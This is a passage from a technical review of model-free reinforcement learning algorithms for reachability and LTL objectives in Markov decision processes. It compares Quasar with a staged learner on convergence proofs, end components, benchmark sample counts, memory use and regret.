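The argument requires $T_s$ to be finite, so Chang and Bansal assume that no end component contains a non-final state. Otherwise the estimates can get stuck too high, as Bozkurt and colleagues noted for estimates that start at 1. This can happen even though Quasar starts them at 0. Suppose the robot in the hall can take the near route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or wait. It tries the near route once and reaches the charger, so the estimate for that route becomes 1. It then waits for the first time, and the estimate for waiting also becomes 1. Further trips lower the estimate for the near route towards 0.9. But waiting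 leaves the robot in the hall, where the highest estimate is now the one for waiting itself, so that estimate never falls and the resulting policy waits forever.

### How new the Q-learning result is

Chang and Bansal describe Quasar as the first model-free algorithm with a guarantee in the limit for reachability. They write that both earlier algorithms estimate a model and reduce the objective to average reward. But Palasamudram and colleagues use no rewards, and the method of Le and colleagues need not estimate a model, since it accepts any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards and some of these are model-free. Combining a model-free one with the two-state reward machine for reachability would seem to give a model-free learner with the same guarantee as Quasar, without the restriction on end components.

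The convergence proof also has a close predecessor in work on stochastic shortest paths, where an agent minimises its expected total cost until a run ends. Chang and Bansal argue that this theory does not transfer because it presumes a policy that reaches the target with probability 1, but their own assumption ensures that every policy reaches some final state with probability 1. If all final states are merged into one and entering a target has a cost of $-1$, the reachability problem becomes a shortest-path problem in which every policy ends the run. John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that undiscounted Q-learning converges in this case, and Chang and Bansal take a lemma about noise from the same paper. They mainly add experiments and a proof for a second version of the algorithm, which stores each run and applies the updates in reverse order.

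The reverse order carries the value of the target back to the start in a single pass. On the Firewire benchmark, where the target is at least 76 steps away, the ordinary version had an error of 1.0 after 280 million samples, while the reverse version had no error after 215 million. The table compares the reverse version with the staged learner of Palasamudram and colleagues. The first two sample counts come from Chang and Bansal, who measured when the error in the estimated value of the initial state fell below 0.01 and stayed there. The last column shows when the policy settled in tests by Palasamudram and colleagues.

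| Benchmark | Best success probability | Quasar, value | Staged learner, value | Staged learner, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million | 55 |
| Rabin 3 | 1 | 7 | 930 million | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | not within 36 hours | 10 million |
| CSMA | 0.5 | 10 million | not within 36 hours | 569 million |

The single-digit counts are less impressive than they look. On its first visit to a state-action pair, Quasar replaces the estimate with the value of the successor, so one successful run sets every estimate along it to 1, whether the true value is 1 or 0.5. Chang and Bansal explain the fast results with a theorem about MDPs in which every reachable final state is a target. Every policy succeeds in such an MDP if it has no end components outside the final states, so the learner doesn't need to find a good one. Pacman and CSMA are better tests, and Quasar does well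 on both, although it received versions whose end components had already been collapsed.

How much memory Quasar saves depends on how the other learner stores its model. Quasar stores one value and one counter per state-action pair. A full table of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, but most of its entries would be zero. Rabin 3 has 27,766 states, 45,636 state-action pairs and only 137,802 transitions, so a learner that stores only the transitions it has observed needs about three entries per state-action pair.

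### Collapsing end components when the support is unknown

Chang and Bansal point out that every MDP can be reduced to one without non-final end components by collapsing each maximal end component into a single state. But computing that reduction requires knowing the support of $P$, which a learner does not know. For the three benchmarks that needed the reduction, Chang and Bansal collapsed the components before learning began.

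A learner that works only from samples may miss an exit and treat a region as closed, as with the door on the far route, or miss a transition back into a region and overlook an end component. The staged algorithm protects against both mistakes by sampling each action often enough for its current guess $p_k$, and it recomputes the components at every stage so that later observations can correct earlier errors. Adding this procedure to Quasar would require recording the observed transitions. The learner would then store the MDP's graph, though not its probabilities, and lose part of its memory advantage. Chang and Bansal call the extension to arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step.

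Collapsing a component also hides movement inside it. If the best exit starts in one particular state, the policy for the original MDP must first bring the agent there. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does this by solving a smaller reachability problem inside the component.

### From reachability back to LTL

Both 2026 papers justify their focus on reachability by noting that it is the core of every LTL objective. If the learner knows the winning region, the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, it can make those states the target and use any reachability algorithm. Once the agent reaches one of them, it switches to a policy that wins from that state.

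Both algorithms take the target as an input, but the winning region depends on the unknown support. A mistake about this region can reduce the satisfaction probability to 0. Suppose the objective is to stay safe forever, the corridor has a risk of 0.001 per step, and the gate has a single risk of 0.3. At stage 7, a learner that wants to be 99.9% sure declares the corridor safe after 881 steps without a violation, which happens with probability 0.41. It then prefers the corridor, whose true satisfaction probability is 0, to the gate, whose probability is 0.7. At stage 10, the guess of 1/1024 is below the true risk, and the learner requires 7,071 steps without a violation, which happens with probability below 0.001.

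The staged method can therefore probably be extended to LTL. The learner would compute the winning region from its recorded transitions at each stage. If the probabilities of computing a wrong region have a finite sum over the stages, only finitely many stages would use one. Palasamudram and colleagues do not prove this, and refer instead to the sink construction of Hahn and colleagues, which a learner can simulate without knowing the support. With that construction, the learner would also have to let $\zeta$ approach 1 over the stages, since any fixed value fails for some $P$. The 2024 algorithm remains the one with a complete proof for all of LTL.

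### Regret

Guarantees in the limit concern the policies that a learner outputs, and ignore how well the agent performs while it learns. Regret measures the latter. If $V$ is the best satisfaction probability and the agent follows policy $\pi_i$ in run $i$, its regret after $K$ runs is

$$R_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(V - J_\varphi(\pi_i)\big).$$

An algorithm is regret-free if $R_K/K$ tends to 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani presented such an algorithm for LTL at ICML in 2025. They also bound its regret after finitely many runs. The algorithm needs a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities to learn which transitions are possible.

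Palasamudram and colleagues call regret guarantees significantly weaker than their own, because a regret-free learner may use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, a learner that used a bad policy only in runs 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make about $\sqrt K$ mistakes in $K$ runs, so its average regret would approach zero even though it never stopped making mistakes.

But the staged learner has no regret guarantee either. It keeps choosing random actions with probability $\mu$ forever, even after all the policies it outputs are optimal. If the robot's far door opens with probability 0.2 and $\mu = 0.1$, the robot takes the near route on 5% of its decisions. It then reaches the charger with probability 0.979 instead of 1, so its regret grows by about 21 for every 1,000 runs. Quasar has the same problem, since its proof allows a fixed exploration rate. A user who trains in a simulator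 and deploys the final policy can ignore this loss, but a robot that learns on real stairs would fall in about 21 of every 1,000 runs.
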